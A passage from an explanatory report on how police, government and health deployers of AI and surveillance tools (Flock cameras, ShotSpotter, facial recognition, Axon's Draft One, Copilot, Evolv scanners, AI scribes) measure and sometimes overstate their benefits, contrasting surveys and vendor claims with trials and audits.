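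They detected no increase in the share of stolen vehicles that owners got back, though the typical recovery came about six hours sooner. In Flock's survey, 42% of 330 agencies said Flock had been involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Both can be true if the cameras mostly find cars that would have turned up anyway. In that case, the survey reports A, while the study's estimate of A − D is not distinguishable from zero. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) presents the 42% figure as consistent with the research and omits the finding on overall recoveries.

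Flock supplied the activation dates and answered questions about the product. It says that it did not fund the study and had no part in its design or results. The crime figures came from the FBI, so Flock did not control them, but the study depends on Flock for accurate dates and a fair selection of agencies. An outsider could check the dates against the agencies' contracts. Flock also made the study possible by sharing dates it could have withheld if it feared the findings.

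A larger uncertainty is that agencies chose when to buy. Flock notes that the drop in theft was concentrated where theft had been worst. Cameras may well do the most good there, but cities also tend to buy them after an exceptionally bad year, and theft often falls after such a year anyway. If the comparison agencies had not been through a similar peak, the 11% is partly a return to normal. But some comparison agencies may have used another vendor's readers, which would make the estimate too low.

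Earlier research is mixed. Mourtgos and Adams describe two randomised trials of plate readers on patrol cars, and neither found that vehicle theft fell. They believe theirs is the first evaluation of fixed cameras, but *An evaluation of a major expansion in automated license plate reader* had already reported fewer shootings, vehicle thefts and property crimes in Atlantic City after police put readers on every road into the city. It found no reduction in violent crime overall. Results can depend heavily on the method. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes a study of roadblocks with plate readers in Buffalo, New York. A simple before-and-after count showed that violent crime fell, but an analysis that allowed for the seasons showed that it rose.

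### Clearance rates in Atlanta

In February 2026, Flock's chief executive wrote that an Atlanta detective had solved 35 homicides in a year using Flock. In May, the head of the Atlanta Police Foundation, which helps run the city's camera network, told a council committee that the major homicide cases were "mostly all solved through the camera network". Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* looked at whether the city was clearing a larger share of its crimes. Police could directly view 3,300 cameras in November 2021 and 28,626 in July 2026.

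| Offence | Clearance rate, 2021 | Clearance rate, 2025 | Range, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 53.4% | 48.0% | 48.0–61.9% |
| Robbery | 25.5% | 25.4% | 25.4–28.8% |
| Aggravated assault | 37.6% | 37.8% | 34.5–39.6% |
| Burglary | 10.7% | 11.6% | 10.6–12.3% |
| Vehicle theft | 9.9% | 10.2% | 3.9–10.2% |
| Theft from vehicles | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.4–2.8% |

These figures make it hard to believe that the new cameras solved many homicides that would otherwise have stayed open, but they cannot exclude a smaller benefit. A 16% improvement would have raised the clearance rate for vehicle theft from 9.9% to about 11.5%, and a wave of Kia thefts changed that rate by much more. The data have no comparison city, so nobody can tell whether rates would have fallen without the cameras. The data also include clearances of crimes from earlier years. 2021 is an unreliable baseline because Flock had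 been in business since 2017, and neither the company nor the police will say how many of its cameras Atlanta has.

The police chief gave a different homicide clearance rate for 2025, 77.55%. That is nearly 30 percentage points higher than the rate in the FBI's data, which come from the department's own reports. The Collective asked the department about the gap, but it did not respond. Until someone explains the gap, the uncertainty about how many homicides Atlanta clears is greater than any plausible effect of a camera.

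### Gunshot detection in New York

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter listens for gunfire through microphones. Software and then a human reviewer judge each sound, and the company alerts the police if the reviewer thinks it was a shot. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) sets out how the city's contract measured performance:

published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other noise)

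The target was 90%. Every alert counts as a success, whatever officers find when they arrive. A missed shooting counts as a failure only if the police learn of it some other way and notify the company.

False alarms therefore improve the score. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and dismissed five, which gave 105/135, or 78%. Adding 165 alerts for car backfires would have raised the score to 270/300, which meets the 90% target. There is no evidence that the company did this, but the contract gave it no financial reason to avoid false alarms.

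In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts across the city. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (caused by firecrackers, for example), and could not confirm the other 771. The system's accuracy that month depends almost entirely on how one counts the unconfirmed alerts.

| Alerts that count as a success | Number | Share of 940 |
|---|---|---|
| All those that officers did not judge unfounded | 893 | 95% |
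| Those that officers confirmed as shootings | 122 | 13% |
| Confirmed shootings that nobody reported to 911 | 33 | 3.5% |

A vendor that treats an alert as correct unless the police report an error would get the first figure. The comptroller's auditors used the second and found rates from 8% to 20% in the eight months they examined. The third comes closest to a counterfactual because callers had reported the other 89 confirmed shootings. But it is probably too low, because shots that nobody reports are harder to confirm.

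The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure, arguing that the records contain only what officers found at the scene and that later evidence may confirm more alerts. This is fair, because an absence of shell casings does not prove that nobody fired. But the department did not track later confirmations, so it could not say how many there were. It could have sent officers back in daylight to a random sample of the unconfirmed sites. SoundThinking also objected in a reply, *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, in which Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) called themselves "mystified" by the report. Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits* gives the company's view that the audit used the wrong metrics.

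The department mainly argued that alerts bring officers to victims faster. When the auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, the advantage was 1 minute 38 seconds. Public data had seemed to show an advantage of about five minutes, but those data covered all critical incidents, including burglaries. The police replied that witnesses hesitate before they call, a delay nobody can time. The auditors' comparison also starts after the company's review, which took 43 seconds on average. Measured from the shot, the advantage is therefore about 55 seconds plus however long the witness waits.

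The auditors advised the department not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. The department answered that an evaluation was not feasible before the renewal, which was almost six months away. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the comptroller later sent the renewal back on procedural grounds because the office cannot refuse a contract over a product's poor performance.

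### Arrests after facial recognition alerts

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of people wanted by the police or the courts. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) reports its results mainly as arrests. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and more than 1,400 in total. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026), the force cited a total of more than 2,100 in declaring that the technology "works", but a running total cannot fall, however badly the cameras perform.

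The Met says that these people "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large". For some, this is very likely. One woman identified by the cameras in Croydon, south London, had been at large for more than 20 years. Another person arrested was a man wanted for a rape in the same borough only months earlier, and detectives were presumably already looking for him. Each counts as one arrest. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that the courts wanted 549 of the 962 people and the Met wanted 347, but the counterfactual depends on how long such people usually stay free when no camera finds them.

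Critics can also misread the counts. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that 193 of 249 arrests in the borough since 2024 led to a charge or caution, and concludes that the cameras failed to identify a criminal in the other 56. But the cameras may have correctly identified some of those people, because someone arrested on a court warrant may not need a new charge.

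The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition cameras on lampposts in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. The force's lead for facial recognition cited this fall as a reason to value the technology.

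The release gives no figure for a comparable area without cameras. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, so some fall in crime was likely anyway, and a change in how crime was recorded could add to it. The arrest rate implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months, and they can hardly have deterred much crime while they were off. Removing 173 wanted people might have reduced crime for longer, but the Met would need a comparison area to show it. The Met cited the pilot's success when it announced static cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (*Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*).

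Outside research on police facial recognition has mostly examined accuracy and bias rather than whether it improves policing. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports that Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li studied trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and concluded that none produced clear evidence of better policing. In the British trials, nobody could count the wanted people who walked past unnoticed. The Met conceded that its testing from 2016 to 2020 was limited, but pointed to later tests by the National Physical Laboratory and to its low number of false alerts, both of which are evidence that the software recognises faces accurately. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, published in March 2026, describes reports on Essex Police's system that also address accuracy and bias. A force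 could measure the benefit by randomly choosing which weeks to run cameras in each area, then comparing how many wanted people it arrested there, by any means, in weeks with and without cameras.

The newest results come from a six-month facial recognition pilot that British Transport Police began at London railway stations in February 2026 and will assess itself. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force then extended the pilot until November and expanded it to the Underground (Police Professional, *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground*, 2026). By late September, the pilot had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but no arrests had come directly from a match, according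 to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

The Croydon cameras scanned a similar number of faces and led to 173 arrests, so the yield probably depends more on the watchlist and the location than on how many people walk past. The Croydon count doesn't show how many of those people officers would have missed without the cameras. In the stations, no match led to an arrest, so the cameras caught nobody whom officers would otherwise have missed, and any benefit so far must have come from deterrence.

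## Asking users how much time a tool saves

Software that drafts police reports or summarises meetings has no countable results such as solved cases, so deployers usually publish the minutes it saves. Most get that number by asking their staff. Timing the work requires computer logs or observers, and a fair comparison also requires people doing the same work without the tool. A survey is cheap and needs no measurements from before the tool was introduced, but the average answer can be far too high even if everyone answers sincerely.

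### How a sincere answer can be wrong

To say how much time a tool saved, users have to remember how long a task took and estimate how long it would have taken without the tool. How tiring the work is can distort both estimates. Correcting a draft is usually less tiring than writing one, so half an hour of correcting may feel shorter than half an hour of writing.

Users can also easily forget the time they spend checking the tool's output. Fortune (2024) described an Oklahoma City police sergeant whose AI tool produced a report in eight seconds that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes to write. But the eight seconds cover only the draft. Suppose a report takes 45 minutes, 25 for entering names and property into the records system and 20 for writing the narrative. If the officer needs 12 minutes to check and correct the AI's narrative, the tool saves 8 minutes, or 18%. An officer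 who remembers only the draft will report a saving of 20 minutes, and one who thinks of the narrative as "the report" may say that the tool did nearly all the work.

Tools also change which tasks people do. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Suppose an analyst uses AI to build three such dashboards in 20 minutes each, instead of three hours each by hand. The analyst can sincerely report saving eight hours. But without AI the analyst would have built none of them, so the tool added an hour of work. The dashboards may be worth that hour, but the department has not gained eight hours to spend on something else.

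Finally, pilots attract enthusiasts. If 200 of a force's 1,000 officers volunteer and save 20 minutes a day each, while the other 800 would save only 2, the pilot's figure of 20 minutes will be correct for the volunteers. Multiplying that by all 1,000 officers gives 333 hours a day, but a full roll-out would save 93.

### Draft One and the 82% claim

Axon, the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to draft police reports from camera audio. Axon advertises it with a testimonial from the police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, which said the tool cut report-writing time by 82%. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates.

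The first experimental test was a pre-registered trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured time using the department's records system, which logged when officers opened and submitted each report. Across 755 reports, the two groups' times did not differ significantly.

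How much that result rules out depends on how one treats a few reports that took very long to finish. Some stayed open for a day or more, presumably while the officer did other things, and these dominate a simple average. The ranges below follow from the published estimates and their standard errors.

| Reports included | Time without AI | Change with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the pre-registered analysis) | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
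| All, on a logarithmic scale | 43 minutes | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 minutes |
| Those under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Those under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

An 82% saving on 111 minutes is 91 minutes, which lies inside the range in the first row, so the pre-registered analysis alone could not rule out the advertised figure. The other analyses in the table could rule it out, but the researchers had not pre-registered them. Leaving out long reports could hide a saving if those are the ones the tool shortened, but the logarithmic analysis keeps every report and gives less weight to extreme ones. Its result makes a saving of more than about 20% unlikely. A second pre-registered analysis, of 6,084 reports from a full year, also found no significant effect.

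Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates for common offences, and that much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. The 82% could therefore be true of the narrative alone. But for the total time spent on a report to fall by no more than 20%, the narrative would have to take up less than a quarter of it. Matthew Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and co-author of the study, thinks officers also spent time verifying and correcting the drafts. Axon says the software can insert deliberate errors that officers must find, which is a sensible safeguard but uses up some of the time saved.

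Many officers nevertheless believed that the tool made them faster. Barter told Proof News that it involved "a lot less thinking" and that this "feels like time savings". *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time. But their views of its speed and usefulness did not differ significantly from those of officers in the control group, who had not been given it. Some of the users' belief may therefore have come from their expectations, and a department that surveyed only users would have mistaken those expectations for experience.

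Axon replied to Proof News that it had based its figures on what many police forces reported. It put the total saving in Draft One's first year at 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. Reports in Manchester had historically taken 55 minutes on average, so saving 22 minutes would have cut the time by 40%, which is half the advertised figure but twice what the logarithmic analysis allows. Other departments may write reports differently, so one trial in one city cannot establish how much time the tool saves elsewhere. But Axon's total is not evidence against the trial's result unless someone compared those reports with similar ones written without the tool. Proof News reports that an analysis of a 2024 trial at the police department in Anchorage, Alaska, reached conclusions similar to Manchester's.

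As in the chest X-ray trial, the deployer helped produce an unwelcome result. The department supplied the officers and the records, and a lieutenant put his name to the finding that the tool saved no time. Manchester ran the trial before fully adopting the tool, which probably helped because its leaders had less to defend. Ian Adams, who led the study, had expected the tool to save time.

### Whether the reports were better

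A tool that saves no time may still be worth buying if it improves the work. In Axon's *Draft One* quality study, 24 experts compared reports without knowing which the software had drafted. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly better on terminology and coherence, and similar on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon's summary gives no rating for accuracy.

In 2026, Adams and other researchers published a test that included accuracy. Ninety-two reviewers made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which were written with Draft One. The reviewers were all sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 22 years. The test was triple-blind, and the reviewers' guesses about which reports used AI were no better than chance.

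The reviewers found no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, quotes Adams's estimate that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The evidence for lower accuracy is moderate. The p-value was 0.038, but the researchers compared six aspects of quality. If the tool made no difference and the six ratings were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low would be about 21%. All six estimates were unfavourable to the tool, which is less likely to happen by chance. However, the same people gave all the ratings, and a reviewer who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything.

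In Boehme and colleagues' survey, Manchester's supervisors thought AI had noticeably improved the quality and completeness of reports, but the blind reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete. Their rating is plausible because the software works only from a transcript, so it misses whatever an officer saw but nobody said aloud. Yet the reviewers approved about 22% of reports with or without AI, so a deployer that judged quality by the approval rate would have found no change.

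### Copilot in the British civil service

The British government's best-known figure for time saved is an average of 26 minutes a day, which users of Microsoft 365 Copilot reported in a survey. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service, which runs central technology projects, gave 20,000 civil servants access to it in the last three months of 2024.

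When the results came out in June 2025, the government announced that AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks a year. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the findings as proof that the benefits of AI had already arrived. The survey supports only the weaker claim that users believed they were saving time. As with Flock's surveys, a large sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. Turning minutes into weeks also assumes that the saving lasts all year and comes in blocks long enough to use.

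The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product over the same months and published the results later in 2025. It had 1,000 licences, and it supplemented what staff reported with interviews, usage data and observed tasks. In those tasks, people with Copilot wrote summaries faster and better. They produced slides faster but to a lower standard, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had led to higher productivity.

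This result is not evidence for or against Copilot improving productivity, though newspapers and critics could easily read it as a finding that Copilot does not work. The department noted that productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. The result still matters when interpreting the 26-minute figure, because the department looked for what staff had done with the time and could not show that the public got anything more as a result.

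The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff with and without Copilot, adjusted for differences between the two groups, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This is stronger than asking users alone, but staff still reported their own times, so the comparison cannot remove errors that only users make, such as thinking a task took less time because it felt easier. The estimate is seven minutes lower than the first survey's, but this does not show that the first survey overstated the saving, since the two surveys covered different people in different jobs.

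| Evaluation | Source of the estimate | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Users' estimates | None | 26 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Business and Trade | Staff reports, interviews, usage data and observed tasks | People doing the same tasks without Copilot | Mixed results by task, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Staff's accounts of their time | Similar staff without Copilot | 19 minutes a day saved |

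### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, compared programmers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with measured times. The 16 programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24% and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

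That slowdown is out of date because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before AI agents could do long programming tasks alone. The error in their estimates is still useful to know about. These were skilled people who had just done the work and had no product to sell, and their estimate differed from the measurement by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the estimate had changed sign.

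| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal that probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, the kind on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

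Enthusiasm for a tool therefore biases the two methods in opposite directions. Enthusiasts are more likely to join a pilot that offers them the tool, which raises the average saving, and less likely to join a trial that sometimes takes it away, which lowers the average. An evaluator of a popular tool needs to report who declined to take part and which tasks participants withheld, whatever the result.

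To get round the problem, METR ran a pilot experiment in which everyone used AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures progress between two models on one task, so it cannot be compared with the 19% slowdown, but it makes the old result even less plausible as a description of today's tools.

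It is harder to tell whether developers still overestimate the benefit. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The trial's 18% cut in time means working only 1.2 times as fast. But the two figures come from different people, the survey took place later, and the trial probably missed the largest savings, so overestimation can explain only part of the difference.

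Other signs suggest that the gap persists. When the survey asked about the value of people's work instead of their speed, the median reported gain fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. The present size of the gap is unknown because METR knows of no study other than the 2025 trial that compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same work.

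METR still defends surveys as cheap, broad and able to address questions that trials cannot. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers instead of users. Asking managers may work less well in a police force or ministry, where the manager may have chosen the tool. Manchester's supervisors were at least as positive as its patrol officers.

### Smaller but real savings for doctors

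The best evidence of a real saving concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) examined 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. It took the times from the software that holds patients' records and compared the change among clinicians who got a scribe with the change among those who did not.

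For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a cut of about 10%. Their total time in the records system fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and the time they spent on it outside working hours did not change significantly. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, worth an estimated $167 a month in revenue. Extending the analysis to visits and revenue is unusual, and it lets a hospital compare the benefit with the price of the licence.

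At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and volunteers may gain more than their colleagues would. On the other hand, the average includes people who had access to a scribe but seldom used it. Among those who used one for at least half their visits, documentation time fell by 27 minutes. Randomised trials also suggest that the benefit is modest and varies by product. In a trial comparing two scribes with ordinary note-taking, one product cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no significant difference. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues in which two scribes both improved some measures of burnout but made clinically significant errors.

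The Manchester police trial could easily have missed a saving of about 10%, since its logarithmic analysis could not rule out one of up to 20%. Finding a saving for doctors using scribes but not for police using Draft One is therefore less contradictory than it seems, and in both cases any saving is far below 82%.

Clinicians also report much larger time savings from scribes than measurements show. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in a Hawaiian medical group through a three-month pilot. Before the pilot, 25 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and during it only six said so. But in the software's logs for the 45 heaviest users, after-hours work fell from 27.5 minutes a day to 23.9, a change that could be due to chance. Time spent on notes over the whole day fell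 by 13.6 minutes, a clearer result.

The survey covered everyone, while the logs covered only heavy users, so the two are not exactly comparable. But heavy users should have saved the most time, which makes the gap harder to explain. Clinicians' ratings of how mentally demanding their notes were fell by 46%, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that this relief may be a benefit in itself, even though the time saved was small. If so, the hospital should report it as reduced strain, because an administrator who mistakes it for hours saved will expect more appointments.

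Having observers time the work with stopwatches would avoid relying on memory or on software logs, which may misjudge how long someone is actually writing. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), five trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital, with and without a scribe that the hospital had built. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without. The total time per patient did not change significantly, but clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%.

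## Control over what is tested and published

A hospital can time its consultations accurately and still mislead readers by publishing results only from the clinic where its AI scribe did best, because readers cannot take the other clinics' results into account.

### One success in twenty trials

Suppose a police force tries a useless tool at 20 stations. At each one, there is a 5% probability that chance alone will produce a fall in burglary large enough to pass the usual test for a real effect. Such a result is called a false positive. The probability that all 20 stations escape one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one apparent success is

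1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The force can then hold a press conference at the successful station and describe its results accurately. The success may also look large, because if each station's estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best of the 20 will show a fall of about 9% on average. A reader who knew about all 20 trials would be less impressed, because a useless tool produces one false positive in 20 trials on average.

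Selective reporting can happen without anyone planning it. If 20 police forces each try the tool at one station, a force with good results will probably announce them, and the others have little reason to announce anything. A vendor that quotes only its happiest customer is also reporting selectively, and that customer may not know how the tool performed elsewhere.

Other choices made after the data come in have a similar effect.

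| What the force does | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Runs one test, planned in advance | 5% |
| Checks ten times as data arrive and stops at the first success | Nearly 20% |
| Picks the best of four measures over three periods | Up to 46% |
| Picks the best of 20 stations | 64% |

Stopping early is risky because each check is another opportunity for a good result to appear by chance, and the trial continues only while the results are bad. The 46% figure is correct only if the 12 results are unrelated. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Pre-registration guards against all these choices, but only if the force also registers the trials that fail and somebody compares the final report with the plan.

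### Favourable periods and easier tests

S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, has disputed claims in vendors' advertising. Flock credited its cameras with a 70% fall in burglaries in San Marino, California, but S.T.O.P. found that burglaries rose over the three years after installation. Both statements could be accurate if burglaries fell at first and then rebounded. Flock also advertised a 43% fall in crime in Dayton, Ohio, but S.T.O.P. says the fall happened before the city installed the cameras.

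A company can also quote a true result from an easier task. Clearview AI sells software that searches billions of images for one person's face, and it advertises accuracy above 99%. S.T.O.P. says that figure is true only when the software compares two photographs. A false match rate of one in a million would be excellent for that task, but at that rate a search of a billion photographs would return about 1,000 wrong faces.

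### A laboratory report on Evolv's weapons scanner

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes Express, a walk-through scanner that uses electromagnetic fields and AI to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), a laboratory at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested it at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The laboratory's public report gave the scanner 2.84 points out of 3, but a longer private report gave it 1.3 for detecting large knives.

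The research firm IPVM obtained the private report through a public records request and shared it with reporters. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs (10 misses). With so few attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%. Even 25% would be hard to reconcile with the chief executive's statement that Evolv had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

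By contrast, NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the scanner detected most guns, though it missed some very small handguns. A high average can hide a poor result in one category. For example, nine scores of 3 and one of 1.3 average 2.83.

Emails that IPVM obtained show how the knife results were removed. In a draft dated 19 January, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". An employee also deleted the 1.3 score and a statement that the system was "incapable of detecting every knife". NCS4 told BBC News that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes to collect feedback. Companies are normally allowed to correct factual errors in a draft, but these deletions removed findings. When BBC News asked, Evolv did not dispute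 the private report's conclusions.

Evolv argued that publishing the details would give attackers a blueprint for getting past its scanners. This is a good reason to conceal which knives the scanners miss, but a weaker one to conceal that they miss many. BBC News reported the miss rate without naming the types of knife.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 5–0 to file a complaint against Evolv together with a proposed settlement. One count concerned the laboratory test. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had advertised the test as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the experiment, worked with the laboratory to remove negative information and sponsored luncheons at the laboratory's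 conferences.

The FTC's other count alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a school's scanner had reportedly missed. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. A vendor can therefore quote a high detection rate from one setting and a low false alarm rate from another, although no customer can have both at once.

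Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said that it disagreed with them, that the case was about past marketing language and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The settlement does not establish how well the scanners work, but the company's description is hard to reconcile with a complaint alleging that they failed to detect weapons reliably.

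A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about tests only if they are not misleading and hold up against all the relevant and reliable evidence. This makes it riskier to quote one good result, but the order does not require Evolv to publish bad ones. Evolv paid no fine. Some schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but schools that had bought 15 or more scanners or first run a pilot of at least 30 days could not. The right to cancel covered about 4% of the company's scanners. Evolv has kept growing since, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

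### What the schools knew

Schools that bought the scanners depended on what Evolv chose to show them. WCNC Charlotte's *CMS spent $16.5 million on body scanners* reports that the school district in Columbus, where the test took place, did not receive the NCS4 report before buying. The district in Charlotte, North Carolina, could not say when it learned of the findings. Evolv said customers could see the results if they asked.

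After the station questioned the Charlotte district, Evolv sent district officials a list of "Talking Points", and the district's chief operating officer praised the company's transparency in reply. By then the district had a success to defend, because it had found 31 guns on its campuses in the 2021–22 school year but only three so far in the next one, after it replaced random searches with scanners.

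The scanners may well have deterred students from bringing guns, especially since they detected nearly all guns in the test. But the district compared part of a year with a full year, and nobody could count the guns it did not find. That year, police officers found a gun in the backpack of a student who had not gone through a scanner.

### Refusing outside tests

A vendor can prevent a test instead of editing an unwelcome report. Stanley (2024) writes in *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products*, an article for the ACLU, that both Flock and Evolv refused to let IPVM obtain their devices. IPVM, which the Capitol Forum describes as a publication with its own laboratory that accepts no advertising or consulting work from manufacturers, had tested all of Flock's major competitors.

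Testers can buy an ordinary camera without telling its maker why they want it. Stanley explains that this is harder with subscription products that run on the vendor's servers, because the vendor controls who has access. Contracts can also restrict what customers publish. Some database companies' licences forbid performance comparisons without permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests displeased Oracle. Evolv's *NCS4 Report Full Version Request Access* offers the full test report on its scanner to security professionals who sign a non-disclosure agreement. A school's head of security who learns about the missed knives this way therefore cannot tell parents about them.

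When a vendor refuses a test, buyers can check its claims only by testing the product themselves. The refusal is not evidence that the product fails, since the vendor may expect an unfair tester or worry about trade secrets. Claims of government testing can also be hard to check. Evolv told BBC News that a British government body had tested its scanner, but the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this. The company later changed its wording to "better reflect the process taken", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

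### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of medical records software, released a model that estimated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders published a thorough check of its accuracy.

The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic reported 76–83% for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found 63% across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

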